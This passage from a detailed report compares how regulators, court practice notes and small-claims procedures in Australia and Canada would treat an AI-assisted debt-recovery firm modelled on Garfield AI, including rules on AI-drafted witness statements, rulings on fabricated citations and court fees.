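| Legal advice from non-lawyers | Possible within an approved service | Possible within an approved service | Not allowed |
| Last known status | Accepting proposals in November 2025; the five-year pilot period ended in October 2026 | Accepting proposals in August 2026 | Paused in July 2026 |

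On paper, Ontario's programme suits Garfield best. According to the Law Society of Ontario's *How to apply* page, it is open to anyone with an idea for delivering legal services through technology, including people who are not lawyers or paralegals. Applicants must show that their idea is innovative and that their product or service is of good quality. The law society discusses its consumer protection criteria with them early in the process.

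An advisory council then decides whether to admit the service. If it does, the provider may operate without breaking Ontario's legal services legislation for an initial term, which the law society can renew. The first participant was Willful, an online service for making wills and powers of attorney. The law society announced in *Law Society's Access to Innovation project approves Willful as first participant* (2022) that the company had a two-year operating phase with set operating and reporting requirements. Providers that meet expectations can receive an ongoing permit, according to the Law Society of Ontario's *Technology Task Force* page.

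The programme admitted Willful 13 months after its launch. By November 2025, the Law Society of Ontario's *Participating providers* page listed eight services. Four dealt with wills and estates. The others were Doormat for home purchases and sales, ImmInspect for checking immigration forms, Incorporight for setting up companies and Counselurdocs for shareholder agreements. The page described none of them as preparing court claims. It also gave no figures for customers, complaints or errors, so it does not show how well the services work.

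Most of these services prepare documents that nobody is expected to contest at the time. A mistake in a will can cause serious harm but may not be discovered for decades. In a debt claim, the opponent will look for mistakes within weeks and may bring a counterclaim. Ontario's experience with wills is therefore useful evidence about admitting and supervising a software company, but much weaker evidence about whether software can handle a disputed claim.

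### Whether Canada has licensed an equivalent

In September 2024, six months before the SRA licensed Garfield, Ontario admitted Philer AI to Access to Innovation to provide property services directly to consumers. The company's announcement, which LegalTech Talk republished as *Philer AI Approved by Law Society of Ontario* (2024), says the platform uses large language models to give home buyers legal assistance. Philer's admission qualifies Owens's statement that Canada has licensed no equivalent to Garfield.

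Unlike Garfield, Philer got a place in a pilot rather than a full law firm licence, and it handles the paperwork for buying a home. Ankita Sharma founded it in 2022 as software for property lawyers. The announcement does not specify how much of the consumer service a lawyer checks. Philer was missing from the law society's list in November 2025. It may have left the programme or never started operating under the approval, or the list may have been out of date.

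British Columbia has approved small claims help from people who are not practising lawyers. The Law Society of British Columbia's *New legal services pilots added to Law Society's innovation sandbox* names John McDonald and Larry Smyth, who each planned to offer legal advice and services for small claims and other disputes. Owens is therefore right that no Canadian regulator appears to have approved an AI-based firm that takes the public's debt claims to court. But regulators have separately approved a language-model service for consumers and human help with small claims, so an application from a company like Garfield would combine two things they have already accepted in some form.

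Ontario approved Philer before the SRA approved Garfield, so it cannot have relied on the English approval. No Canadian regulator or AI-based provider appears to have cited that approval since. An applicant could still use it as evidence that another regulator had examined this kind of product, but the SRA has published no test results for a Canadian regulator to check.

Timing may now be a bigger problem than the entry conditions. Access to Innovation began as a five-year pilot, and that period ended in October 2026. It is unclear whether the law society has extended the programme, closed it or made it permanent. A company that wanted to enter Ontario would need to find out first, because without the programme it could operate only through a firm owned by lawyers or paralegals.

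### British Columbia's no-action letters

British Columbia's law society opened its sandbox in November 2020 to services that address unmet legal need, as Burns (2020) reported in *Law Society of B.C. launches ‘innovation sandbox’ on expanding access to justice*. The application is short and free. Applicants describe the service, its expected clients, how it would improve access to justice, the people involved and their training, and any risks to the public.

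According to the Law Society of British Columbia's *Frequently asked questions* page, staff then check that the proposal is complete and pass it to an advisory group that includes people from outside the law society. The group considers whether the applicant is likely to provide the service competently and ethically, whether the public would benefit, and whether the proposal leaves significant risks unaddressed. It makes a recommendation to the law society's executive committee, which decides.

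The law society gives a successful applicant a "no-action" letter, promising not to prosecute the provider or seek an injunction as long as the provider offers only the listed services and keeps to the conditions. The provider must report every month. The letter has no fixed end date, but the law society can revoke it.

The law society publishes each letter on its website, so the public would have a clearer record of the firm's conditions than the SRA has provided for Garfield. A letter for a debt recovery service could specify which claims the software may handle and which documents a lawyer must read.

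The scheme protects customers less in other respects. Unlike an English law firm, a provider may operate without professional liability insurance if it tells consumers so. If an uninsured provider's software missed a deadline and the user lost the right to sue, the user might have a good claim against a company that could not pay. The law society also stresses that admitting a provider does not mean endorsing its quality or competence.

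A no-action letter gives no right to appear in court either, so providers must ask the judge for permission. This would not rule out Garfield's model, because it uses independent barristers for hearings. But its software also files claims, and the law society's promise not to act does not change the statutory ban on starting cases without authority. A defendant might raise that ban in court, so a cautious company would have the user file the claim.

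By March 2021, four months after the launch, the Law Society of British Columbia (2021) had received 32 proposals, and its executive committee had considered half of them. The proposals included AI legal research and representation in small claims court. The society's *First applicants accepted to the Law Society's innovation sandbox* reported six approvals, among them Willful and SimpleArb, a digital tool for negotiating settlements. The society was still inviting applications on its *Submit a proposal* page in August 2026.

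The province's statute also allows a person to apply to the law society's executive director for an exemption from the ban on unauthorised practice. The application must describe the applicant's "education, training and credentials", which suits an experienced individual better than a software company. An AI provider would have to explain whose training counted and might also offer test results.

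### Alberta's paused sandbox and Saskatchewan's limited licences

Alberta's governing benchers approved a sandbox on 1 October 2021 (Law Society of Alberta, 2021). It is for services that the existing rules do not allow. Applicants must show a clear public benefit, identify foreseeable risks, carry suitable insurance and have a plan for closing the service safely. They sign an agreement and report regularly. If the law society ended a provider's project and the provider continued, the society could seek an injunction.

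The scheme excludes legal advice given by non-lawyers. The Law Society of Alberta defines legal advice as analysing the facts and recommending a specific course of action based on the law. Software that recommended how a freelancer should answer a counterclaim would come close to that definition. Having a lawyer review and adopt the recommendation could solve this problem, and the company would then need relief mainly from the ownership rule. But the law society can relax only its own rules, not requirements set by statute.

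The Law Society of Alberta's *Innovation Sandbox Year-in-Review* gives the fullest application figures of the three schemes. Of 25 applications in one year, the society approved four and declined four, while 11 were under review and six had been delayed or gone dormant. Three of the declined applicants were paralegal organisations that wanted to give legal advice, and the fourth did not need the sandbox. The figures show how firmly the society applied its ban on advice from non-lawyers, but not what happened to clients.

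The Law Society of Alberta's *Approved Sandbox Participants* page lists One Family Law as an approved participant that advises separating couples together. Lawyers ordinarily avoid acting for two people whose interests conflict, so the approval shows that Alberta will relax an important professional rule when lawyers provide the service.

None of this helps a new applicant for now, because the law society had paused its review of applications by July 2026 and gave no reopening date. Changes to the province's legal profession statute were due to take effect on 1 September. They included a statement that the society regulates in the public interest, according to *Alberta legal regulator president highlights Legal Professions Act changes in update letter* (So, 2026). That puts an existing legal principle into the statute but does not by itself open law firms to outside owners.

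Saskatchewan ran a four-year pilot that led to 38 limited licences for non-lawyers, who served 9,165 clients, according to Davidson (2026) in *Law Society of Saskatchewan annual report details limited licensing, public complaints portal*. The province then changed its legislation to allow such licences permanently. About 240 clients per licence suggests demand for cheaper help. But a limited licence makes an identifiable person responsible for the work, so Saskatchewan did not have to decide how to license a service delivered mainly by software.

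### Checking AI output in Ontario

A lawyer or paralegal running a Garfield-style firm in Ontario would also have to follow the law society's guidance on AI. If the human verification that Owens mentions must cover every document, the firm could not adopt Philip Young's sampling plan, though his stated practice before the trial would come much closer to meeting that requirement.

Legal Aid Ontario's *2026 update to Lawyer Self-Report* (2025) names three texts in the guidance: a summary of professional obligations, a set of practice tips and a longer paper on licensees' use of generative AI. Since January 2026, lawyers who take Legal Aid Ontario's cases have had to confirm each year that they have read all three and are complying with them. Those who ignore the guidance might lose publicly funded work.

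Ontario's conduct rules also encourage lawyers to use technology. Under the commentary to those rules, lawyers "should develop an understanding of, and ability to use" technology relevant to their practice (quoted in Lim, 2026). In *The Competence Gap*, a prize-winning essay published by the Canadian Bar Association, Lim argues that this is too much to expect of small firms without practical help, because the law society has not endorsed any tools and a sole practitioner has no IT department to test them. Lim proposes subsidies and a list of vetted products.

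Lim also points out that the law society has a statutory duty to facilitate access to justice. The same part of the Act requires any restriction on who may provide a legal service to be proportionate to its purpose. An AI company could use both provisions to argue for admission, but they do not entitle it to a licence, and the law society must also protect the public interest.

The guidance is written for licensees, but a technology company in Access to Innovation would follow the conditions that the law society set for its service. A lawyer might therefore have to verify every AI-written document while the company faced a different standard for the same claim. The law society could prevent this by including the verification requirement in the company's conditions.

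### British Columbia's vote and its new regulator

In July 2026, lawyers in British Columbia voted on a proposal for their law society to assess software for confidentiality, legal privilege and transfers of data across borders. Leena Yousefi and Ari Wormeli of the Vancouver firm YLaw made the proposal. Mach (2026) explained in *Lawyers ask BC Law Society to create certified, 'safe' to use list* that a lawyer using a certified product for an approved purpose would not breach duties in these areas merely by using it. Lawyers could still choose other products and would remain responsible for how they used any product.

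The proposal covered ordinary email and cloud services as well as AI. Wormeli argued that thousands of lawyers were each reading the same terms of service and guessing whether a product was safe. Critics thought the law society would need to spend heavily to keep up with changing technology. Wormeli replied that the burden was even greater for small firms.

Lawyers rejected the resolution on 8 July by 986 votes to 845, with more than 400 abstentions (Mach, 2026, *Annual LSBC meeting*). Nobody at the meeting spoke publicly against it before the vote, so the reasons for its defeat are uncertain.

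A win would not have forced the law society to create the list. Under the province's statute, members can demand a referendum if 5% of them sign a petition and the benchers have not substantially implemented a resolution after 12 months. The result binds the benchers only if at least a third of all members vote and two-thirds of the voters are in favour. The July proposal had the support of 46% of those who voted for or against it.

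The list would have done little for Garfield in any case. It dealt with whether lawyers could safely put client information into a product, not whether the product drafted sound claims, and it would not have let a software company serve the public. A lawyer-owned firm that rented Garfield's software might have benefited, because certification would have settled some confidentiality questions in advance.

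In 2024 British Columbia's government passed legislation to replace the law society with a single regulator for lawyers, notaries and paralegals. The law society and the Trial Lawyers Association of British Columbia challenged the legislation, arguing that it undermined the profession's independence. The province's Supreme Court rejected the challenge in April 2026, according to Narcity's *B.C. lawyer overhaul bill survives court challenge* (2026). The law society was still acting as regulator at its July meeting.

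Bringing paralegals under the new regulator could eventually give British Columbia a system closer to Ontario's, where a small claims business does not need a lawyer at its head. It also creates a risk for companies that enter the sandbox now and plan to invest in a service for several years, because the current law society can promise not to prosecute them but its successor might not keep that promise.

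## Court rules on AI-drafted documents in Australia and Canada

A firm like Garfield AI could probably find a lawful way to open in Australia or Canada, but courts might still reject some of its documents. The biggest obstacle is in New South Wales, where courts forbid the use of generative AI to write witness statements. Garfield's software drafted four witness statements for Taquidir. The ban covers the Local Court, where a freelancer would sue over an unpaid bill. Victoria and Queensland have no equivalent ban, and the courts that hear small claims in Ontario and British Columbia appear to have no AI rules of their own. In those places, the greater risk for a firm is how a judge may respond to a mistake.

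Courts make most of these rules in practice notes or practice directions, which are published instructions on how to prepare cases and documents. Each normally applies only in the court that issued it, so a state's Supreme Court can restrict AI without affecting a small claim in a lower court. In June 2026, UNSW Sydney's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession listed more than two dozen documents about AI from Australian courts, tribunals and regulators, and at least two more have followed.

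### New South Wales bars AI from writing evidence

The Supreme Court of New South Wales wrote the strictest Australian rules, Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025. The state's District Court adopted the note, along with any future amendments, in its *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024). The state's Local Court did the same in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for all its proceedings from 12 January 2026, so the rules now apply to small claims.

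The note defines generative AI as technology that creates new content from patterns in its training material. It excludes tools that only correct spelling, transcribe, translate or format. It covers private systems as well as public chatbots, so a firm could not avoid the rules by building its own platform. According to Neilson (2024) in *‘Not a substitute’*, lawyers who break the ban on AI-written evidence could be in contempt of court, and the court could reject the material.

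Nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit or witness statement, or to alter, strengthen, dilute or rephrase what a witness has written. Every affidavit and witness statement must state that generative AI did not generate its content. In exceptional cases the court can permit the use of AI, but only for an attachment.

Lawyers may use AI for other work, including preparing chronologies, indexes and witness lists, summarising documents and drafting written submissions. The author of AI-assisted submissions must verify in the text that every case and statute cited exists, is accurate and is relevant, and must do the same for references to the evidence. The author cannot rely solely on another AI tool for this check. Garfield does not propose cases, but its skeleton arguments would still need this verification because they refer to evidence and perhaps to legislation.

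The note also protects documents that a party is compelled to hand over. A firm may put them into a language model only if it is satisfied that the platform will keep them confidential and that they will be used only for that case, not to train a model. This would matter once a defendant had produced its own records in answer to a claim.

The New South Wales rules mention pleadings in neither the permitted list nor the ban. They require a disclosure in evidence and a verification in submissions, but neither in a claim or a defence. England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, thought the rules required, or appeared to require, a statement about AI use in pleadings, but the text does not support that reading.

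These rules may change. Chief Justice Andrew Bell announced a review in November 2025 and invited comments until 18 December, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Civil litigation practice and Gen AI* (2025). The UNSW list still described the note as under review in June 2026, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December 2026. Bell has called himself "unapologetic" about being more cautious than other jurisdictions, though Lawyers Weekly also reported his view that better technology might resolve some of his concerns.

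A new note would automatically apply in the Local Court, but it might not be enough to lift the ban. The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) announced that amendments to the state's civil procedure rules, reflecting parts of the current note, would start on the same day as that note. Those rules would also need to change.

The state's civil tribunal, NCAT, which hears consumers' disputes with traders, has a modified version of the note. NCAT's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) has applied to all its proceedings since 7 April 2025. Its plain-language summary, *Use of Generative AI in Tribunal proceedings* (2025), tells parties not to use generative AI to produce or alter any part of a statement. In September, the Tenants' Union of NSW still presented the direction to tenants as current in *NCAT’s procedural direction about Generative AI* (2026).

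### Victoria asks for checking and an explanation

The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) issued its own note, SC Gen 25, on 14 May. People may use AI to prepare any court document, including evidence, if they follow the note. They do not routinely have to declare that they used AI, but anyone who files AI-assisted material must be ready to identify the passages that AI produced and explain how they verified them, and the court can order them to do so.

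A Garfield-style firm could meet this requirement more easily than most lawyers if it planned ahead. Software can record which words came from a template, the client or a language model, and what a lawyer changed. A solicitor who pasted chatbot text into a draft six months ago may not remember any of these details.

The harder requirement is that people verify AI content "with meaningful human control". The court does not define the phrase, but it expects people to check facts, adapt the text to the situation and confirm that each source supports the point it is cited for. They may not rely on one AI tool to confirm another's work, though they may look at an original source stored inside an AI product. Lawyers who rely on unverified output risk being referred to the state regulator and ordered to pay costs themselves.

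For witness statements, the Victorian court asks for "particular caution" and requires a final version that reflects the witness's "own knowledge and words". A witness there could start from an AI draft and correct it until it matched what they remembered and how they would put it. In New South Wales, using software to write that draft would break the rules, however carefully the witness corrected it afterwards.

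The County Court of Victoria followed in June with a note that has nearly the same requirements, as Hall & Wilcox explained in *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026). Neither note governs the Magistrates' Court, which hears small debt claims, and the UNSW list contains no AI note from that court. The Victorian Law Reform Commission found in *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* that the Magistrates' Court had not adopted the higher courts' earlier guidelines either.

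The commission also cited a survey in which only 29.1% of Victorian lawyers had read those earlier guidelines. If as few lawyers read the new notes, many will use AI in court documents without knowing the rules. A firm that builds the rules into its software would have an advantage, but it would repeat any misreading of them in every case.

A freelancer in Victoria might instead take a dispute over services to the state's civil tribunal, VCAT. VCAT's *Use of generative artificial intelligence* applies to all tribunal proceedings and covers when parties should disclose their use of AI. A firm would therefore have to follow different instructions depending on where its client filed.

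### Queensland and the federal courts

The Queensland Supreme Court's Practice Direction 5 of 2025, *Accuracy of References in Submissions*, addresses a narrower problem. It is the direction on citations that QLS Proctor mentioned, and it does not cover pleadings or letters sent before trial. The District Court and QCAT, the state's tribunal for small debts, adopted it, but the UNSW list shows no equivalent from the Magistrates Courts. Of the documents Garfield's software can produce, the skeleton argument most clearly falls under the direction. For the others, the main control in Queensland is the solicitor's professional duty to check the work.

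The Federal Court of Australia published its generative AI practice note on 16 April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Generative AI practice note issued by Federal Court of Australia*, the court recognised that AI could reduce costs and improve access to justice but expected any use of it to be consistent with people's existing obligations. In August, the Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), which reviews government decisions, adapted the note for its own cases.

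The Federal Circuit and Family Court issued a direction on 29 May. Its *Practice and procedure update* (2026) tells parties and lawyers to verify AI output independently and to be able to explain which tool they used and how they reviewed the results. The court may disregard material that breaks the direction.

These national rules would rarely affect an unpaid invoice, because state courts and tribunals hear ordinary debt claims. But a freelancer who argues that she was really an employee and is owed wages could bring a small claim under federal employment law in the Federal Circuit and Family Court, whose AI direction would then apply.

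Hall & Wilcox see a "clear consensus" emerging among Australian courts, based on notes that four courts issued between April and June 2026. The notes have much in common, including stricter treatment of public chatbots than of private systems. New South Wales differs because its ban on AI-written evidence makes no exception for private systems. Tasmania's Supreme Court added guidelines in October, and lawyers who ignore them may face disciplinary proceedings or personal costs orders (Carolino, 2026, *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use*).

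Judges also differ in their understanding of AI. Neilson (2026) reported in *‘Lack of uniformity’* that a Federal Court judge had complained of a "lack of uniformity" in what judges and tribunal members know about AI, its uses and its risks. A national firm can expect two magistrates to react differently to the same AI-drafted claim, even where the written rules do not differ.

### Declarations and certificates in Canada

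In December 2023, the Federal Court of Canada introduced the country's best-known rule on declaring AI use, which it revised in May 2024. A party who files a document containing AI-generated content must declare this in the opening paragraph. The rule covers systems that can create new content, not software that only follows preset instructions. For a firm built like Garfield, it would therefore apply to text from the language models but not to forms the expert system filled in. The court has promised not to hold a declaration, by itself, against the party who makes it.

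A freelancer would rarely need to make one, because the Federal Court hears immigration cases, patent disputes and challenges to federal decisions, but not ordinary debt claims between private parties.

Ontario requires a certificate about legal sources rather than a declaration about AI. Since December 2024, a lawyer who files a factum, the written argument for a hearing, has had to certify that they are satisfied that every authority in it is authentic, whether software or a junior lawyer found it. Sources from government websites, the free database CanLII and commercial legal publishers count as authentic unless there is evidence to the contrary.

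The certificate comes from Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure, but the Small Claims Court has separate rules. A small claims judge may borrow from the general rules to fill a gap, so a judge who received a long written argument could ask for a similar certificate. A typical debt claim there has no factum (written argument), though, and even in the higher court the certificate does not cover claims, defences or witness statements.

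Some other provinces and territories went further in 2023. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench told parties to indicate how they had used AI to prepare their filings. Yukon's Supreme Court required anyone who relied on AI for research or submissions to name the tool and its purpose. Alberta's three courts issued a joint notice asking for human verification of AI-generated submissions. The notice used the phrase "meaningful human control", which Victoria later adopted. It covers small claims because the Alberta Court of Justice is one of the three courts.

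These directions predate most of today's AI systems, and a firm would need to confirm that each court's text is unchanged. British Columbia appears to have no general rule on parties' use of AI in either the Provincial Court, which hears most small claims, or the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles those up to C$5,000.

### What Canadian rulings on false citations show

*Zhang v. Chen* (2024) was the first widely reported Canadian case in which a lawyer cited fake cases generated by AI. A father had asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to let his children visit him in China. His lawyer cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the mother's lawyers could not find them. The court had no AI rule, but Justice David Masuhara still called citing fake cases an abuse of process.

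The judge accepted that the father's lawyer had not meant to deceive anyone and refused to award special costs, which punish seriously improper conduct. But he made her personally pay for the extra work the false cases caused, and told her to check her other files for the same problem. He did not need a special AI rule, because courts already had power over lawyers who waste an opponent's time.

The Alberta Court of Appeal considered a question closer to Garfield's business in *Reddy v. Saroya* (2025). An outside contractor had prepared a lawyer's written argument, which cited cases that did not exist. The court held that the lawyer whose name appears on a document is ultimately responsible for it, whoever drafted it. The same reasoning would apply to a lawyer-owned Canadian firm that rented its software from a separate technology company. The lawyer might sue the supplier afterwards, but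 would still be responsible to the court for the document.

Canadian courts and tribunals have dealt with false citations in more than 150 rulings. The true number of incidents is higher, because this total includes only those that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. Many involve people without lawyers. In *Specter Aviation v. Laprade* (2025), for example, Quebec's Superior Court ordered a man who represented himself to pay C$5,000 after he relied on invented authorities.

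The consequences vary widely. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an immigration lawyer used an AI research tool, cited cases that did not exist and did not make the declaration the Federal Court requires. The court ordered the lawyer to pay C$100. The case also shows that a declaration rule is limited because it depends on the honesty and attention of people who are already failing to check their work.

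For someone deciding whether to license a debt recovery firm, the 150 rulings are useful evidence of how courts assign blame, but much weaker evidence of how often AI-drafted documents contain errors, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents passed through the same courts without trouble. The rulings also concern a kind of error that Garfield's ban on proposing case law largely prevents. A debt claim is more likely to contain a wrong date, a missing term or an allegation that the evidence does not support. Those mistakes seldom lead to a ruling about AI, since the claimant just loses or settles for less.

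### One claim in five places

Suppose a freelance consultant sues a restaurant group for 13,000 dollars under an oral agreement, and the group counterclaims. The sum is about the value of Taquidir's award in Australian dollars. A firm uses language models to draft all her documents and has a lawyer check them.

She would probably file in the Local Court in New South Wales, the Magistrates' Court in Victoria, QCAT in Queensland, the Small Claims Court in Ontario and the Provincial Court in British Columbia. The table shows how the rules in each place apply to her documents. The Victorian entry is based on the Supreme Court's note, as the best guide to what a magistrate might expect.

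| | New South Wales | Victoria | Queensland | Ontario | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter before claim | Probably allowed | Allowed | No AI rule | No AI rule | No AI rule |
| Claim | Not barred; no declaration | Allowed; explain if asked | No AI rule | No AI rule | No AI rule |
| Reply to the counterclaim | Not barred; no declaration | Allowed; explain if asked | No AI rule | No AI rule | No AI rule |
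| Witness statements | Barred; must state that AI did not generate the content | Allowed with caution; explain if asked | No specific bar | No AI rule | No AI rule |
| Bundle | AI may prepare the index and chronology | Allowed; explain if asked | No AI rule | No AI rule | No AI rule |
| Do the higher court's rules reach her claim? | Yes | No, but VCAT has its own note | Yes, but only for submissions | Not directly | No known rule |

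"No AI rule" does not mean that the firm can file whatever the software produces, as *Zhang v. Chen* showed.

The New South Wales ban on AI-generated evidence may cover even the letter before claim, which seems the safest document to generate because the claimant sends it before any case exists. The ban extends to "other material tendered in evidence", and claimants often tender this letter to prove that they asked for payment. Read literally, that would rule out tendering a letter written by a language model. The judges were probably thinking of material created for the trial, but a cautious firm could avoid the doubt by producing the letter from a fixed template.

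The claim raises fewer problems under the AI rules because it states the consultant's case, and everyone expects a lawyer to have chosen the words. The reply to the counterclaim falls under the same rules but needs closer checking, since a template can't anticipate what the restaurant group will allege. If the group was compelled to hand over internal records, the firm would also have to meet the New South Wales confidentiality conditions before giving those records to a language model.

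The five places differ most in how they treat her witness statement. To comply in New South Wales, the firm would have to redesign that part of the service. The practice note allows AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to a statement, and its definition of generative AI excludes transcription. The software could therefore build a chronology from her emails, and could probably ask her questions and transcribe her spoken answers. A lawyer or the consultant herself would then have to turn the transcript into a statement without using a language model to tidy it. The firm would have to repeat this for every other witness, some of whom may never have used its software.

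Written statements may matter less in Ontario, where small claims witnesses usually testify in person. The rules let a party rely on a witness's signed statement if the other side receives it at least 30 days before trial. The other side can still summon the witness for questioning.

The bundle is the easiest document for an automated firm because every court that mentions this work allows it, and a person can check the index against the pages in a few minutes. The remaining danger is that the software leaves out a document that hurts or helps the client's case, which that check would not reveal.

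### Whose words are in a witness statement

Courts treat witness statements differently from claims because they use statements as evidence of what a person saw, heard and remembers. A statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, so that the other side can test it by questioning the witness.

A small change of wording can defeat that purpose. Suppose the consultant tells the software, "I think he said about 500 a day, and we'd sort out the rest later," and a language model turns this into "We agreed a daily rate of 500 dollars, payable on invoice." The second version is clearer and more useful to her, but it removes her uncertainty and adds a payment term that nobody mentioned. If the dispute were about whether two people made an agreement and on what terms, as Taquidir's was, the model would have invented the answer to the main question.

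The consultant might approve the new version in good faith. It sounds like what she meant, and after reading it several times she may come to remember the conversation that way. Her approval is therefore a weaker check here than for an invoice number, which she can compare with a document.

The obvious reply is that solicitors have always interviewed witnesses, chosen which parts of their answers to include and written them up in tidy paragraphs. The Civil Justice Council, in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), acknowledged that solicitors usually prepare witness statements. The rules of England's specialist business courts let a lawyer take "primary responsibility for drafting" a statement. If a lawyer may replace a hesitant sentence with a fluent one, it is hard to see why it would be improper for software to do the same.

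The business courts limit how lawyers prepare witness statements. A statement must come from a record or notes of what the witness said and must not go beyond them. Lawyers should avoid leading questions, and a lawyer must sign a certificate. If the wording is disputed, the court has an identifiable lawyer with professional duties and, in principle, a set of notes. The council worried that without a duty to keep such records, AI-assisted statements could mislead.

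But this is an argument for keeping records, and software can keep better ones than a busy solicitor. A firm like Garfield could store every question, answer and version of the draft, and give them all to the court. It could also have an independent lawyer check its standard questions for leading ones before any client saw them. A solicitor taking notes by hand does none of this. A ban makes more sense for a chatbot that keeps no records than for a system that keeps a complete one.

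A stronger reason to treat the two differently is that a language model's errors tend to look normal. A solicitor who hears "about 500 a day" knows that the witness said nothing about invoices. A language model generates likely text, and because most agreements of this kind include a payment term, it may add one the witness never mentioned. The same model might also write statements for thousands of claimants, with similar phrases and similar confidence. Judges would then lose some of the odd details and awkward wording that help them tell one person's memory from another's.

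The ban disadvantages people who cannot afford a lawyer. In New South Wales, a claimant who writes poorly may not use AI to rephrase her statement, while a wealthier opponent can pay a solicitor to improve his. The exceptions for spelling and translation help a little, though not for someone whose account is accurate but disorganised.

The English case *Godwin v. Godwin* (2026) shows how difficult it is to tell whether an AI tool has polished a witness statement or rewritten it. The defendant and his former wife said that they had written their own statements and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. They could not produce the original drafts, so the High Court could not see what the tool had changed. According to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, the judge treated their evidence with caution.

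AI can also affect what a witness says in court. In *R v. FGD* (2026), an English criminal case, the complainant's phone contained AI-generated practice questions for cross-examination, with suggested answers. The Court of Appeal held that this was prohibited coaching. Reed Smith warn that the same danger exists in civil cases. Garfield prepares its users for trial and can properly explain the procedure and what to expect, but a feature that drafted answers for them to rehearse would be prohibited coaching.

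### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

The Civil Justice Council has spent much of 2026 working out where England should draw these lines. In its interim report in February, the council said Garfield "could be called an AI law firm" and that a human lawyer oversees all of its documents. That supports Philip Young's account of the firm's practice before the trial. The council gave no source, though, and "oversight" could mean anything from reading each page to checking a sample.

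The council saw no need for a declaration about AI use in claims, defences and skeleton arguments as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. It pointed out that AI is becoming so common in legal software that lawyers may soon struggle to tell when they have used it, so a declaration might lead to arguments about the software and delay the case. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026) reports that the council kept this position in the final version, published in late October with 15 recommendations, and also rejected a general duty to identify the tools.

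Witness statements were the exception throughout. The interim report proposed that the lawyer declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial statement, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. This wording closely follows the New South Wales note, which the council had summarised a few pages earlier. Respondents to the consultation feared that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*.

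The final report moved the declaration from the lawyer to the witness. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) explains that witnesses would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. Lawyers who sign a statement themselves would need to make the declaration only if they were giving evidence of facts.

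The council stressed that it was concerned with the result, not the tool. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the declaration would not prevent anyone from using a particular product. The English proposal is therefore more flexible than the New South Wales rule, which forbids rephrasing altogether. A witness in England could perhaps let AI correct a clumsy sentence if the meaning stayed the same.

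The scope of "influenced" is less clear. The law firm CMS had already predicted arguments over the narrower phrase "generating content" in the interim version and advised people to avoid AI in witness statements until clearer guidance arrived. If Garfield's software asks a claimant whether anyone else heard a conversation, and she then remembers a colleague at the next table, the question has influenced her evidence. A solicitor's question would have had the same effect, and nobody would think it improper. The eventual rule will need to distinguish between AI that helps a witness remember something and AI that supplies the memory.

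The council's recommendations are not yet law. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for England's civil courts, would have to draft a practice direction. The council also asked for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers, a group its working party had not been asked to consider.

The interim report proposed putting the new declaration in Part 32 of the English Civil Procedure Rules, which contains the ordinary rules on witness statements, but it did not discuss small claims. Almost none of Part 32 applies on the small claims track, where judges can take a more informal approach to evidence. Unless the committee extended that plan to small claims, the declaration would not automatically apply to a case like Taquidir's. If it did apply, her witnesses would have had to state that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of statements that Garfield's software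 drafted.

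## What a comparable claim would cost in Australia and Canada

A freelancer owed about £7,000 could sensibly sue in Australia or Canada with a service priced like Garfield's, but on the same figures she could also hire an inexpensive solicitor or sue without help. Court fees are much lower than in England, and the four places compared here (New South Wales, Queensland, Ontario and British Columbia) all have a simplified procedure for a debt of this size. The argument that cheap preparation makes debts worth pursuing is strongest for much smaller sums, roughly 1,400 to 2,900 Australian or Canadian dollars.

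At the exchange rate Robbie used, the £7,000 debt is about A$13,200 and the £400 service costs about A$750. The Canadian figures below use a rate of C$1.85 to the pound, so the debt is about C$13,000 and the service costs C$740.

### Where she would sue

In New South Wales, the claim would go to the Small Claims Division of the Local Court. The division's limit is A$20,000 before interest, according to the Australian law firm LegalVision. The court's *Fees* page lists a filing fee of A$179 for an individual and A$358 for a company.

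Queensland's tribunal, QCAT, hears debt claims of up to A$25,000. The fee for a claim above A$10,000 is A$405.60. The *Queensland Civil and Administrative Tribunal Regulation 2019* sets it at 358 "fee units", and Queensland's *Acts Interpretation (Fee Unit) Regulation 2022* sets the value of a unit at A$1.133 until June 2027.

Ontario's Small Claims Court has accepted claims of up to C$50,000 since October 2025 (Government of Ontario, *Small Claims Court Jurisdiction and Appeal Limit*, 2000). It charges C$108 to file a claim and C$308 to set a trial date (Government of Ontario, *Small Claims Court*, 2016), and both fees will rise with inflation on 1 January 2027. British Columbia's Provincial Court hears claims between C$5,001 and C$35,000 and charges C$156 to file a claim of this size (Government of British Columbia, *Small Claims Rules*, 1993).

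| | New South Wales | Queensland | Ontario | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears the claim | Local Court, Small Claims Division | QCAT | Small Claims Court | Provincial Court |
| Limit | A$20,000 | A$25,000 | C$50,000 | C$35,000 |
| Filing fee | A$179 | A$405.60 | C$108 | C$156 |
| Hearing fee | None listed | None listed | C$308 | None listed |
| Lawyer at the hearing | Allowed | Only with permission | Allowed, as are paralegals | Allowed |
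| What the winner recovers besides the debt and interest | Court fees and a limited sum for a lawyer | Filing, service and search fees | Court fees and usually up to 15% of the claim | Court fees and reasonable expenses, but not a lawyer's fees |
| Evidence | Mainly written statements | Documents and spoken evidence, sometimes under oath | Mainly witnesses in person | Mainly witnesses in person |

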